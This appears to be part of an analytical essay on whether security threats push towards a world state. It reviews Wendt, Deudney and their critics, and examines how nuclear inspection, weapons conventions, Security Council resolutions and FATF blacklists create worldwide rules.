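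Alesina and Spolaore acknowledge that their model leaves out alliances, and suggest that each "country" in it could partly stand for a group of allies. Support for this reading is mixed. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, as the model would predict, but NATO has since doubled from 16 members to 32.

Nuclear deterrence probably helped small states as well. It made the great powers more cautious about fighting each other, and some of them extended protection to their allies. A fairly small country with its own nuclear weapons can also deter a much larger one. But nuclear weapons spread during the same decades that American alliances grew and conquest lost its legitimacy, so we cannot separate the effects of these three changes just by counting states.

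The Persian Gulf is a closer comparison because several small states there lost the same protector at once. In 1968 Britain announced it would withdraw its forces by the end of 1971. Nine sheikhdoms discussed a federation, and seven of them formed the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain and Qatar chose to become separate states and later hosted major American bases. Kuwait, already independent, had no such bases when Iraq annexed it in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following year.

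## The argument that destructive weapons lead to a world state

An ally can drive an invading army out of a small state, as Kuwait's allies did in 1991, but it cannot reliably stop a nuclear missile. Some thinkers conclude that governments can no longer protect their people. Thomas Hobbes argued that people should accept a national state because it protects them, and these thinkers apply the same reasoning to a world state.

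Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and a weaker neighbour can stab him or gather friends against him. Without a government nobody is safe, and anyone who fears an attack has a reason to strike first. So everyone does better by obeying a common power that can punish violence.

Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons raised, but he did not want a sovereign over them, because their subjects could still make a living. States are also harder to destroy than individuals, since they have guards who keep watch while others sleep, and they usually survive the death of their king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hobbes also thought states could gain from leagues, which he called "profitable for the time they last". His reasoning holds only while states are hard to destroy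 and ordinary people can live through the wars between them.

### States without a shell

In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued that nuclear weapons had removed both conditions. Fortresses and armies had formed a hard shell around the territorial state, and people had given their loyalty to whoever could keep enemies outside it, but bombers and missiles can fly over these defences.

Daniel Deudney later developed this into a general theory, which *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) summarises. As weapons become more destructive, governments have to organise protection over a larger area. Artillery helped late medieval kings defeat their feudal lords, and the resulting kingdoms protected people fairly well for centuries. Nuclear missiles can cross a continent in minutes, and Deudney argues that a determined attacker can now easily destroy a state, so only a worldwide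 arrangement would be large enough to protect people.

Jebari and Adler call the people who reasoned this way after 1945 "nuclear one-worlders". These people disagreed about how the world would unite. The American writer James Burnham predicted in 1947 that atomic weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on them. Albert Einstein hoped that governments would agree to a world constitution and hand over their offensive weapons.

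Neither has happened so far. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949 but did not use them to found a world empire. A plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has given up control of its arsenal to a higher authority. Herz conceded in 1968 that the territorial state had lasted better than he expected.

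Two leading American realists, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008), neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for creating one by waging war on the Soviet Union, which would have risked the catastrophe the world state was meant to prevent.

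The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave two reasons why the need for a world state might not produce one, and Wendt accepts both. First, unlike a murdered man, a nuclear power can strike back after it is attacked, for example from submarines. Governments that trust this deterrent may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

Second, Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing state, but creating one is harder. Whoever disarms first is at the mercy of those who are still armed. The soldiers who enforce an agreement to disarm would also be armed, so someone would have to restrain them, and someone else would have to restrain that person.

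Deterrence may still fail eventually. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one war would be 39 per cent over a century and 92 per cent over five centuries. But governments often accept dangers of this kind. Craig reports that Deudney thinks states may well tolerate anarchy even though it will sooner or later lead to nuclear war.

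### Wendt's five stages

Wendt thinks fear alone cannot create a world state, so he adds a second motive. His world state could have few powers beyond its monopoly on force. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics, and even their own armies, as long as a common authority decided when to use them.

Anarchy is one source of pressure towards a world state. States that do not trust each other look for better weapons, and when one state finds them the others copy it, much as Turchin says ancient societies did. Wendt adds that anarchy itself therefore makes war between equals more destructive with each round of copying.

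The other source is what Wendt, following the philosopher Hegel, calls the struggle for recognition. To recognise people in this sense is to accept, whether or not one admires them, that they have rights and that harming them needs a justification. People want recognition for themselves and for the groups they belong to, and some risk their lives for it in revolutions. Rulers can withhold it for a long time, but suppressing the demand takes a lot of resources, and respect they extract by force is worth little to them.

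Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages:

1. **System of states.** States treat one another as enemies without rights. A strong state may conquer its neighbours, but if it denies them recognition they will eventually rebel and break up the empire. Evenly matched states wear each other out until they agree to recognise one another. Wendt sees the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, as roughly this kind of agreement.
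2. **Society of states.** States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars, for instance over a province. Citizens have less reason to die in such wars, because their country's survival is not at stake. As weapons make war more costly, they press their leaders to give it up.
3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help another. If a revolution brings an aggressive government to power somewhere, its neighbours may have to face it alone.
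4. **Collective security.** States promise to defend each other. Suppose A and B are at peace and C threatens B. A has a reason to help, because if C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe. But the promise is voluntary. Any state can leave, rearm and decide for itself whom to attack.
5. **World state.** No country may make war on its own decision, and a common authority enforces everyone's rights.

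These stages are a theoretical sequence, and Wendt does not claim that history has followed them exactly. He also allows for relapses, such as the Second World War.

He admits that the step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to justify, but he gives three reasons for expecting it. People will remember what the earlier wars were like. States that already defend each other have little reason to keep the arrangement voluntary unless they want to be able to change their minds. Above all, he argues that recognition is not secure while it depends on someone else's goodwill, so people will keep pressing until they can enforce it.

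Great powers would lose most from this step, since they can already protect themselves and treat weaker states much as they like. Wendt argues that this advantage will shrink because small states and terrorist groups will acquire more destructive weapons, and medium-sized states may merge to balance the great powers. He thinks a great power will eventually find that it is better off granting recognition than defending itself against everyone who wants recognition.

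Wendt thinks only a world state would be stable, because it could prevent secession and nobody in it would have an unmet demand for equal rights. A world dictatorship would not be stable, since its subjects would keep struggling against it. A world state would have no foreigners to define itself against, but Wendt suggests it could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany does with the Nazi period.

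In the January 2003 draft, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. Jebari and Adler report his guess in the published article as about 200 years, and in a later lecture Wendt said "100 or 200". He says that nothing in the theory depends on the date, which is true because the theory contains no estimate of how long any stage should take.

### How much of this is about security?

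Fear of violence explains much of the movement through the first four stages. Evenly matched states stop trying to conquer each other because the wars ruin them, citizens turn against limited wars partly because they don't want to die, and one state defends another to keep its own border safe. None of this creates an authority above states, and Wendt relies mainly on recognition to explain the final step to a world state. In a later interview with Science 2.0, he called recognition the most important driver of world state formation and gave technological change "a subsidiary role".

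If he is right about that, his theory offers only limited support for the claim that security demands centralise authority. But the two motives overlap. One of the rights people want others to recognise is the right not to be killed, and someone who wants a court to enforce that right wants both security and respect.

The desire for respect is easier to tell apart from the desire for security where people are already safe. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and since then no authority above the two countries has had the power to force Sweden to respect Norwegian independence. Few Norwegians seem to feel that this makes Swedish respect for them incomplete. Wendt could reply that Sweden's attitude might change over a few centuries, but then Norwegians would want enforcement because they feared what Sweden might do, which is a concern about security.

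Wendt later added a moral argument in a published lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015). He says that liberal democracies contradict their own principles when they claim the right to decide alone whether to kill foreigners. In his view, power should be accountable to the people it affects, yet Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade Iraq. He concedes that nobody can force the United States to join a world state, but he thinks Americans will eventually find it hard to live with the contradiction.

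This may be a good reason to want a world state. It is a weaker reason to expect one, because countries have lived with such contradictions for a long time. The United States declared all men equal in 1776 but kept slavery until 1865, and ending it took a civil war.

### Evidence for a direction

The lecture offers three trends as signs that the world is moving towards a world state: the long fall in the number of independent polities, European integration, and governments' growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise the use of force. But conquest caused much of the fall in the number of polities, and Wendt himself thinks unwilling subjects make a political union unstable.

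The other trends look less impressive now than when Wendt spoke. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and Russia tried to conquer Ukraine in 2022 without seeking international approval. Wendt also cites the Libyan war of 2011 as a case of UN authority. The Security Council did authorise force there to protect civilians, but the intervening governments also helped overthrow Libya's ruler, which many states thought went beyond the resolution.

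Wendt allows for setbacks like these and claims only that larger steps forward will follow, so they do not refute his theory. He also treats the rise in the number of states since 1945 as support, because he argues that a people has to win recognition before it can freely join something larger. That is plausible for former colonies. But if a fall and a rise in the number of states both count as support, counting states cannot test the theory.

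A better test would be what peoples do after they gain recognition. If Wendt is right, secure and equal states should be the most willing to put their armies under common control. European Union members have pooled more authority over trade than most countries have, and many share a currency. But they have given up far less control over their armies, as Wendt acknowledges.

### Choice and secession

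Wendt is one of the founders of constructivism, the school that explains how states behave by the ideas and identities they share. He made his name by arguing that anarchy is what states make of it, so colleagues were surprised when he called a world state inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's argument both neglects human agency and relies on it, and that it distracts from the conditions that could make a world state possible. At every stage, leaders have to learn from wars, citizens have to resist them, and great powers have to see where their interests lie. If they can choose differently, it is hard to see why a world state is certain.

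The 2003 article answers that people choose how and how quickly a world state forms, even though they do not choose the outcome. It compares the process to a kitten growing into a cat without intending to. People are still responsible for how much suffering occurs along the way, and governments that join early can get better terms. This is a fair reply to the objection that the theory leaves people with nothing to do, but it does not show that they could never settle permanently for something else, such as nuclear deterrence among a few cautious powers.

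In his comparison with a kitten, Wendt also says that a normal organism becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts its growth. A nuclear war could interrupt political development in the same way, and this becomes more likely as weapons become more destructive. At most, then, a world state is inevitable if civilisation survives long enough.

A world state might also break up. Wendt says an outside shock could cause it to fall apart for a time, but that it would treat a rebellion as a crime and would eventually recover. However, his world state may let countries keep their own armies, in which case a member that wanted to leave would already have soldiers, officers and weapons. He finds much the same weakness in collective security. In 1861 the seceding American states seized federal arsenals and built an army partly around their own militias, and the Union needed four years of war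 to defeat them. Giving the world state the only army would reduce this danger but give countries even more reason not to join.

### The case for many states

In *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, Korab-Karpowicz (2018) questions whether a world state would bring peace. He draws on Niebuhr and Morgenthau, who argued that people obey a government largely because they share a community and a rough idea of justice, and that force cannot replace these. The American states could unite in the 1780s because their leaders mostly shared a language, a religion and the experience of a war against Britain. The world's peoples have no such community, so a world government would have to hold them together by force. Kant warned that such a government might become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

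Korab-Karpowicz argues that a common government does not guarantee peace, citing a count of 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, of which 28 per cent (about 78) were civil wars. This shows that governments often fail to keep the peace at home. But the other 200 were not civil wars, and a successful world state might prevent wars of that kind.

He also argues that separate states can be safer than one state containing hostile groups, and gives the partition of India and the break-up of Yugoslavia as examples. India is a poor example because partition in 1947 led to massacres that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and India and Pakistan have since fought several wars and acquired nuclear weapons. We cannot know, though, whether a united India would have been worse.

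His other main argument comes from John Stuart Mill, who attributed Europe's progress to its diversity. Separate states can try different policies, and one bad ruler cannot stop the others from experimenting. This is a strong objection to a world government that runs schools and industry, but a much weaker objection to Wendt's world state, which would control only organised violence.

Korab-Karpowicz would rather strengthen the United Nations, whose members keep their sovereignty. He accepts that its security system works only when the major powers agree, and he blames its recent failures on governments that use force without permission, above all the United States. He and Wendt both see lawless great powers as the main problem, but Wendt wants an authority that can overrule them, while Korab-Karpowicz relies on them to restrain themselves. Korab-Karpowicz's approach is more achievable but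 gives small states less protection.

### Shared control without a monopoly of force

Deudney agrees with the nuclear one-worlders that states can no longer protect their people separately, but he now considers a world state impractical and dangerous. In his alternative, as Jebari and Adler describe it, states would make their nuclear weapons less ready for use, separate the weapons' parts and slow the steps needed to use them. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could fire. Deudney calls this kind of system of mutual restraint "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and from rule from above.

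Britain and the United States had a small arrangement of this type between 1959 and 1963. British crews operated American Thor missiles, but each launch needed one key from a British officer and another from an American, so neither government could fire the missiles alone or command the other to do so. Deudney's idea would extend this principle to rivals. If warheads were kept in jointly guarded stores far from their missiles, a government that wanted to attack would need days or weeks to prepare, giving the others time to respond.

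Deudney's system would centralise some of the rules but divide the means of enforcing them. States would lose the power to use their most destructive weapons independently, and a common body would make rules about those weapons. But nobody would gain the power that each state lost, since the common body could not launch an attack or conquer a disobedient member. In Butcher's terms, states would keep their own laws and taxes and most of their control over their armed forces. Craig nevertheless describes an earlier version of this system as a formal world government, so people who use that phrase may mean very different institutions.

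It would also answer part of Kavka's objection about disarming first, because members could give up their ability to attack quickly without giving up deterrence. The system would be weakest if a great power decided to take its weapons back. Jointly guarded stores would delay and expose the attempt, but the other members would still have to choose between rearming and giving in. Deudney's theory explains why such a system would be useful, and he claims only that integration is probable. According to Korab-Karpowicz, he has accepted that founding a world state might require a catastrophic war.

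### Do three theories agree?

Jebari and Adler combine these arguments into a broader forecast. They ask whether the risk of human extinction will eventually fall, and they think a "world system of governance" would reduce it. They define this as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with legitimate authority and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state, Deudney's system or a close union of independent countries.

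Jebari and Adler argue that theorists from three leading schools of international relations expect something like a world state. Realists such as Deudney point to nuclear weapons, and Wendt makes a constructivist argument. Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, democracies to avoid fighting each other, and international institutions to accumulate because they are hard to create but easy to maintain. Jebari and Adler do not choose between these theories, and claim only that one version of a world state is likely to emerge.

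The agreement among rival theories is not strong evidence for a world state, because the theories are not independent and most of their supporters do not reach that conclusion. Wendt borrows the argument about weapons from Deudney, so the two theories share a premise. Most realists, including Waltz and Mearsheimer, expect anarchy to continue. Many liberals think states can cooperate without any authority above them, and Wendt cites Robert Keohane, one of Jebari and Adler's main liberal sources, as an example.

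The probability we give the forecast should depend on how strongly each theory supports it. Suppose each school is equally likely to be right, and a world system of governance has a 10 per cent chance of emerging if realism is true, 40 per cent if liberalism is true and 70 per cent if constructivism is true. The overall chance is then the average, 40 per cent. Finding a realist who expects such a system doesn't change this number unless their argument convinces us that realism makes it more likely than we assumed. The calculation also assumes that one of the three schools is right, and they could all be wrong.

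The broad definition makes the forecast easier to fulfil, but it creates two problems. The definition already includes less war, so it is trivially true that such a system would reduce the risk of war. The versions that states would join most readily are probably also the easiest to leave, whereas Jebari and Adler need a reduction in risk that lasts for centuries or longer. They reply that supporters of each theory consider their own version stable, but this does not help much because each school rejects some of the assumptions behind the others' confidence.

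They estimate when the system might emerge by extrapolating from the growth of trade and institutions, assuming that liberals are right about the effects of both. World trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 60 per cent in 2008, but only to about 63 per cent by 2022. Trade also expanded rapidly before 1914, then shrank during two world wars and a depression.

Even if trade grew steadily, we could not use it to predict when states will accept a higher authority. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, yet Singapore is still a sovereign state with compulsory military service. Trade may give countries a reason to avoid war and agree on common standards, but there is no known level of trade at which they hand over their armies.

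The examples of growing institutions have a similar problem. Jebari and Adler mention the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994, and the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002. The Helsinki Accords were not legally binding, and the United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention. The United States, Russia, China and India, which together own the great majority of the world's nuclear weapons, have not joined the court.

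## How security threats become worldwide rules

Governments have agreed on many worldwide rules against dangerous weapons, terrorism and disease without creating an authority that could force the great powers to obey. They have used three main routes, which differ in who controls them:

| Route | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties with inspection | The governments that negotiate them | An international inspectorate | Any state, by staying out or leaving |
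| Decisions of the United Nations Security Council | The Council's 15 members, five of which have a veto | A committee of the Council, mainly by reading states' own reports | Legally no UN member, though a permanent member can veto a rule before it exists |
| Exclusion from markets | A club of governments, most of them rich or large | The club's assessors | Formally any state, but refusal can cost it foreign business |

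The nuclear one-worlders wanted something stronger than any of these. In 1946 the United States proposed it for a single technology.

### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began as a report for the State Department by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the group did not trust inspection alone to prevent cheating. It wanted a UN body to own the world's uranium mines, refineries and reactors capable of military use. The body would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

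Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Cheating would be easier to recognise because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Offenders would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

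Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants around the world was meant to reassure governments, but it would also have given each host a head start on building a bomb.

The order of the steps caused more trouble. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the United States went on making bombs until the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring all atomic bombs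 to be destroyed within three months. It also left each country to punish its own offenders and kept the Security Council veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, the difficulty Kavka later identified.

On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the Soviets objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Americans, who were demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, would not give up their deterrent without adequate controls.

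Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought vital to its defence. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

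Fear made a radical proposal respectable enough that the United States, the only country with the bomb, officially offered to give it up. But both the American and Soviet governments thought their own bombs would protect them better than an international authority would.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 avoided the problem of who should disarm first by letting five countries keep their weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb before 1967, and they promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

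Nuclear inspection works like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the records. They try to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium, before anyone could use it. Iraq evaded this system before 1991 by building facilities it did not declare. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states can decline to sign it.

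In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those also had the Additional Protocol. The agency could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The number is low mostly because the agency has not finished its evaluations. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the figure for 2025 was again 75, with evaluations still under way for another 63 states that had accepted both agreements.

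In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits the test-ban and non-proliferation agreements with helping to ensure that there are nine nuclear states instead of dozens. But Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence that the agreements worked, because it may simply have been wrong. American protection may also explain why West Germany and Japan did not build bombs, though they could have. Another difficulty is that countries with little interest in nuclear weapons are more willing to join the non-proliferation treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to seek the weapons. Trager notes that some critics think the treaty has done more harm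 than good, because civilian technology helped some countries start weapons programmes.

Some governments have refused to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iran remains a member but has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The agency can no longer confirm where that uranium is, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

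The IAEA has no army, so its members have to decide how to punish a violation. In Iran's case, two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, used force on their own authority, and Israel is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They damaged Iran's programme, but the agency now knows less about what remains of it.

### Chemical weapons have inspectors and germs do not

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. They declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit chemical plants and verify that weapons are destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of about 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks in July 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

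Syria shows how far this system reaches. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation, but the following year the convention's members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW name the perpetrators itself. They still could not make the Security Council act on the findings.

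The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but provides no inspectors to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would expose defence research and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats.

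Trager attributes the difference between the two conventions to military usefulness. Governments considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield, so they wanted proof that rivals had given them up. Technology probably mattered too. A useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, whereas a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, often in equipment that also makes vaccines. Timing also helped the chemical treaty, though it cannot explain the American decision of 2001. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, just after the Cold War, while in 1972, the year of the biological convention, Moscow still refused to admit foreign inspectors.

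A greater danger does not reliably produce a stronger authority. An infectious germ could kill far more people than a gas, yet the chemical weapons convention has inspectors and the biological one does not. The comparison suggests that governments accept intrusive checks when the checks are likely to work and they expect rivals to use the weapons. Bans without inspectors may still have some effect. Trager points out that scientists could not now openly admit to working on biological weapons, although he accepts that nobody can know how many such weapons would exist without the convention.

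### Laws by order of the Security Council

A government can stay out of a treaty, but under the UN Charter all members must carry out the Security Council's decisions. For decades the Council used this power in particular conflicts, for example to order sanctions against Iraq. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it went much further. In a meeting that lasted about five minutes, it unanimously passed Resolution 1373, which requires every country to:

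- make it a crime to finance terrorism
- freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts
- deny them refuge
- punish terrorist acts as serious offences

These duties apply to all terrorism and have no end date, and the lawyer Paul Szasz wrote that the Council had started legislating.

Governments complied quickly on paper. All of them had reported to the Council's new Counter-Terrorism Committee within about two years. Only four states had ratified the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing before the attacks, and about 190 belong to it now. We can't credit the resolution with all of this, because the attacks had frightened many governments and the United States was pressing them to act.

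The resolution did not define terrorism, so each government chose its own definition. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed counter-terrorism laws in the decade after the attacks, and found many of the laws dangerously broad. Ethiopia used its 2009 law to imprison journalists, including Eskinder Nega, who received an 18-year sentence in 2012. Countries' laws therefore became more alike in form but forbade quite different things, and some governments used a worldwide rule to punish dissent at home.

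The Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires countries to prohibit private groups, including terrorists and smugglers, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export, but the resolution does not limit governments' own arsenals.

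By the end of 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report on how they were carrying out Resolution 1540, up from 176 in 2016. But a report may describe a law that nobody enforces, and the committee responsible has no inspectors and visits a country only by invitation.

The reactions of India and Pakistan are more informative than the number of reports. India, which had no seat on the Council, said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan, which had a seat, questioned the Council's right to legislate but voted for the resolution. Within about a year both had passed laws covering much of what the resolution required. They also wanted the world to see them as responsible nuclear powers, so the resolution was probably only one of their reasons.

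Courts can resist the UN Security Council too. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had no fair chance to challenge the accusation. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases.

### How a list can change a country's laws

The G7, a group of leading industrial democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. The FATF took on terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. It has 40 members, most of them rich or large economies. Its 40 Recommendations for governments include confiscating criminal profits, making banks identify their customers and finding out who really owns companies. The FATF cannot order anybody to follow them, but more than 200 countries and territories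 have promised to do so.

Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and agrees on reforms with them. Its "black list" is for the worst cases, which in recent years have been Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take special measures against these countries.

In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks do most of the enforcing. Suppose a bank in London handles dollar payments for a small bank in a country the FATF has just listed. The London bank now has to check those payments more carefully, and its regulator may fine it for a mistake. If the account earns little, closing it is cheaper than keeping it. Importers in the listed country then find it harder to pay their suppliers, and they and the local banks press the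 government to pass the laws the FATF wants.

Morse found that after the FATF introduced a new listing procedure in 2010, listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to its standard sooner than others did. Thailand, for example, passed new laws early in 2013, a year after the FATF had issued a stronger warning about it, and left the list that June. The difference could partly reflect the FATF's choice of countries, since it lists those with weak laws, which have more to change. But Resolution 1373 had required all countries to criminalise terrorist financing since 2001, and many had not done so properly nine years later. The threat to these countries' banks seems to have done more to change their laws than the legal duty did.

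Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs a country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Robert Kudrle (2009) found that earlier blacklists of tax havens had no consistent effect on banking. A government that fears losing foreign business may change its laws whether or not a listing would reduce that business.

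### Do the new laws reduce crime?

The evidence for an effect on crime is much weaker. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But it found that nearly all of them were only weakly or moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered money. The rules may still deter some criminals or raise their costs, but nobody knows how much laundering there would be without them.

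Small terrorist attacks are particularly hard to prevent through financial controls. A Norwegian defence research institute studied 40 jihadist cells active in Europe between 1994 and 2013 and found that about three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Most of the cells relied at least partly on their members' own wages and savings, which look no different from anyone else's. Financial controls are more likely to hurt an organisation that has to pay thousands of fighters.

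In Pakistan, grey-listing led to prosecutions as well as changes in the law. The country was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2020 its courts imprisoned Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and earlier Pakistani governments had repeatedly detained and released him. Deaths from terrorism in Pakistan rose after 2021, mainly because the Taliban's victory in neighbouring Afghanistan strengthened other groups, so we cannot tell from national totals whether the prosecutions prevented any attacks.

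### Recent withdrawals and failures

Several of these rules have weakened while the dangers they address have grown. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries own about 90 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

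The 1997 landmine ban is an unusually clear case of fear weakening a shared rule. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave it. In a joint statement that March, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that the military threat to their region had grown significantly since their countries joined and that their soldiers needed more freedom to choose weapons. The treaty bound the five states but not Russia, which never signed it and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

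More than 150 countries remain members, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The treaty lets members leave after six months' notice, but not while they are fighting a war. Ukraine could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every few years ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American delegates insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to this and to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each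 failed because of a single regional dispute. An American arms-control campaigner quoted in AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) puts more of the blame on the major powers' neglect of the treaty. Delegates had also dropped a direct call for talks on a successor to New START to try to reach agreement.

The failure to agree on a statement is less serious than it sounds. A statement needs the consent of all 191 parties, so almost any dispute can block it, and the parties' legal duties under the treaty continue without it. It would be much more serious if several members followed North Korea out of the treaty.

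Health rules have moved both towards and away from centralisation. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. Under a planned system, participating drug companies would aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations. The members left the details for a later annex and agreed that no country could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Governments would not give an international body emergency powers like those they had used themselves, even after a pandemic that killed millions of people.

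The United States took no part in the vote. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American contributions. The country left a year later. It also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. Such amendments bind every party that does not opt out in time. The WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

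### Do strong states exempt themselves?

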